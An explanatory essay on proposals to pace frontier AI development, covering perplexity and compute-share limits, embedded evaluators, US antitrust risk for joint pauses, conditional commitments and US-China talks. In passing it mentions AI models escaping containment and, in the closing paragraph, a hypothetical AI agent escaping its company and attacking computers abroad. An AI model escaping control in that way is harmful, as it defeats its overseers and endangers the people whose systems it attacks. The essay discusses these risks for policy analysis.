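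Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor its models well enough, perhaps with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. The companies would also agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

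Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay gives no number for the first limit, names nobody to enforce it and sets no penalty for crossing it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares the essay's title, called it "a fancy … way of saying there are no limits". That is fair, since a company could accept both of the essay's principles and change nothing. Still, the condition about monitoring could become a usable trigger if developers agreed on a test for it.

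Choosing a limit will be hard. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Without such predictions, developers can't set the limit just short of the point where a dangerous ability appears.

### Why perplexity compares badly across companies

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes their models' loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one company's system divides the passage into 25 tokens, its model's loss is 0.8 per token. If the other's divides it into 20 longer tokens, its model's loss is 1.0 per token, which makes that model look much worse than it is.

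Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for this, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its internal source code. A rival can't repeat that test unless OpenAI shares the code, and OpenAI's models might have an advantage if they trained on similar code. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and test every company's models on it.

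Perplexity also measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. If OpenAI had accepted a perplexity limit at GPT-4's level in 2023, it could still have made most of that progress.

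Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose files anyone can download, and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure the result transfers to closed models. If it held for the leading companies, and their models would otherwise gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would still gain about 7. They might gain more, because a company that could no longer improve its pre-training would move staff and chips to the later stages of training.

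Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but said that a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. One advantage of a perplexity limit over a limit on computing power is that it would count the gains companies keep making by finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips.

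### Limiting the share of computing power

Another option is to limit what companies use their chips for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record all its computing, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. The company can keep all its chips running and use the remaining computing power to serve customers or study safety.

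A company could cheat by labelling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand this, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends counting doubtful work as capability research. A company would then gain less by relabelling its jobs, though some real safety work would use up its allowance.

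This proposal is close to the common rule in Gan's race model, which held every laboratory to the same research share. Like that rule, it becomes less restrictive as computing power grows. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20% of it supports more research after a little over ten months than 66% did at the start, so the permitted share would have to keep falling.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work. The proposals by Pachocki, Amodei, and Dean and Larsen make the idea more concrete, but they limit different things. A company could stay under OpenAI's perplexity limit while spending most of its chips on reinforcement learning, or observe Amodei's 90-day wait while starting a much larger pre-training run. An effective agreement would probably need more than one measure.

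### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

A rival has to believe the figures, whatever the measure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

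OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms may be adequate for a report on a company's safety practices, but they are less suitable for policing a slowdown. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped large training runs, and an evaluator found that one had secretly restarted. A 30-day delay in publishing would give that company a 30-day head start. Redactions could also hide the size of the run, which the company would reasonably consider confidential. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate, suspected in November that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contained figures similar to OpenAI's perplexity scores, though he had no inside information.

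An agreement could solve much of this by letting evaluators say immediately whether a company was within the limit, without giving details. Rivals would know whether to keep waiting but would learn little about the company's products. METR already works inside both companies, so it could apply the same standard to each.

Evaluators also have to find violations, and six people can't watch every job in a company that runs thousands of experiments. They depend on complete computing records and on employees who speak freely. The companies admitted these evaluators voluntarily, and one that planned to cheat might restrict their access first. Amodei's November principles would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would make it harder for a company to restrict them.

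### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that no justification is considered. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing to develop and release less.

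A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But the companies could still face years of lawsuits. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a delay that cost customers $200 million could cost the companies $600 million. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

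The risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may not pause |
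| Companies sign an agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal *per se* | Lawyers may advise against signing |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Between the two | One company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The law requires a pause | Little, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Congress would have to pass it |

Notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing cheats would make a pause work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Pachocki's proposal carries less of this legal risk than a signed agreement, because each company would adopt the common limits individually.

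Sharing safety information is usually less risky under antitrust law, because a company that tells its rivals about a security flaw isn't agreeing to sell less. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if the sharing was properly designed. They distinguished this from sharing competitively sensitive information such as prices and business plans. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably warn Anthropic about a way that models escape containment. It would be riskier for OpenAI to tell Anthropic when its next model would be ready and how long it planned to hold the model back.

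Felstead suggests that the two agencies issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would remove most of the problem, though he thinks one is unlikely soon. He opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

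The government could also sponsor an agreement. The Defense Production Act has allowed it to organise voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. That arrangement would be a natural model for a temporary AI slowdown, but only if the administration wanted a slowdown.

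Under a 1961 Supreme Court decision known as *Noerr*, antitrust law generally doesn't prohibit competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore take much less legal risk by lobbying Congress together for a law that slows them and their rivals than by privately agreeing to slow down.

### Where "we slow if they do" fails

Without a deal, a company can announce that it will slow down if others do. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research and policy arm, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is more useful than silence because rivals learn that their restraint might bring a response. But it is only a prediction of what Anthropic would do, and Anthropic gets to judge whether the other developers have met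 the condition.

If every company offers to slow down only if its rivals do, each can wait for another to start, and all of them can keep racing without breaking a promise. They could avoid this by naming a start date or by taking turns at small steps. For example, each could delay for two weeks and extend the delay only if the others match it.

A commitment that takes effect only if everyone joins is also fragile. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 59% (0.9⁵). If four were enough, the commitment would have a 92% chance of taking effect, but if only four joined, they would have to accept some risk from the fifth, which might be the least careful.

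False alarms could end a pause that everyone was observing. Suppose each of five companies has a 2% chance each month of being wrongly accused of cheating. The chance of at least one false accusation over six months is then 45%. If any accusation let the others resume at full speed, the pause would probably not last a year. It would last longer if an accusation first led to an inspection and rivals could resume only after a confirmed violation. Felstead quotes the Anthropic Institute's essay as saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

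Even a public offer can create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with inviting its only rival to collude. On a public call with investors, Valassis's chief executive had offered to end a price war if the rival stopped pursuing Valassis's customers. The company settled. An AI company that offered to delay a dangerous model if a competitor did the same would have a much better reason than raising prices, but it would still be proposing that they compete less.

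### Companies outside the agreement and incumbents inside it

A pause among the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up. If a company outside the agreement is six months behind the members' shared capability limit and keeps its pace, it will reach that limit in six months. By then, the members would need either its agreement to stop there or a law requiring it to.

Open-weight models make this harder because their developers can't take back downloaded copies. Others can then improve the models outside the reach of any evaluator. A limit on open-weight developers would therefore have to stop them before they published. In July, Anthropic declined to sign a letter defending open-weight models and published its own position, which Willison quotes. Amodei warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban".

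Sacks and others suspect that the leaders want to protect their position. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere. Sincere people can still propose a rule that favours their employer, so the design of the limit matters more than their motives.

A fixed limit on capability would hold back the leader first and let others catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader scores 174 on Epoch's index and a rival scores 164. If both may gain at most 7 points a year, the gap could still be 10 points a year later. If neither may exceed 175, the rival can close nearly all of the gap. It is therefore harder to dismiss OpenAI's thresholds as protection for the leader than it would be to dismiss a uniform limit on the rate of progress, although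 any fixed limit also prevents a newcomer from overtaking.

### China and the autumn talks

US officials' main objection is that China won't slow down, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers continue at the old American pace. The Chinese would catch up in a year. If the Americans slowed by only a quarter, their lead would last two years. Either way, the Americans would be six months behind their original schedule by the time the Chinese caught up, so spreading the slowdown over a longer period doesn't increase the total delay.

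This calculation assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress, which is doubtful. Chinese developers train some models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, slower American progress would also slow China, and the Americans could delay longer than their current lead suggests. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which would have a similar effect.

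In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, OpenAI proposed an international approach led by the United States. It would include complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

The two governments have since agreed on much less. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

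Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Even if both governments honour it, the agreement concerns how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it.

The incident channel could help if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that the attack was not deliberate. A joint slowdown would need much more, because each government would have to know what the other's largest data centers were training, and neither has announced a way to check.
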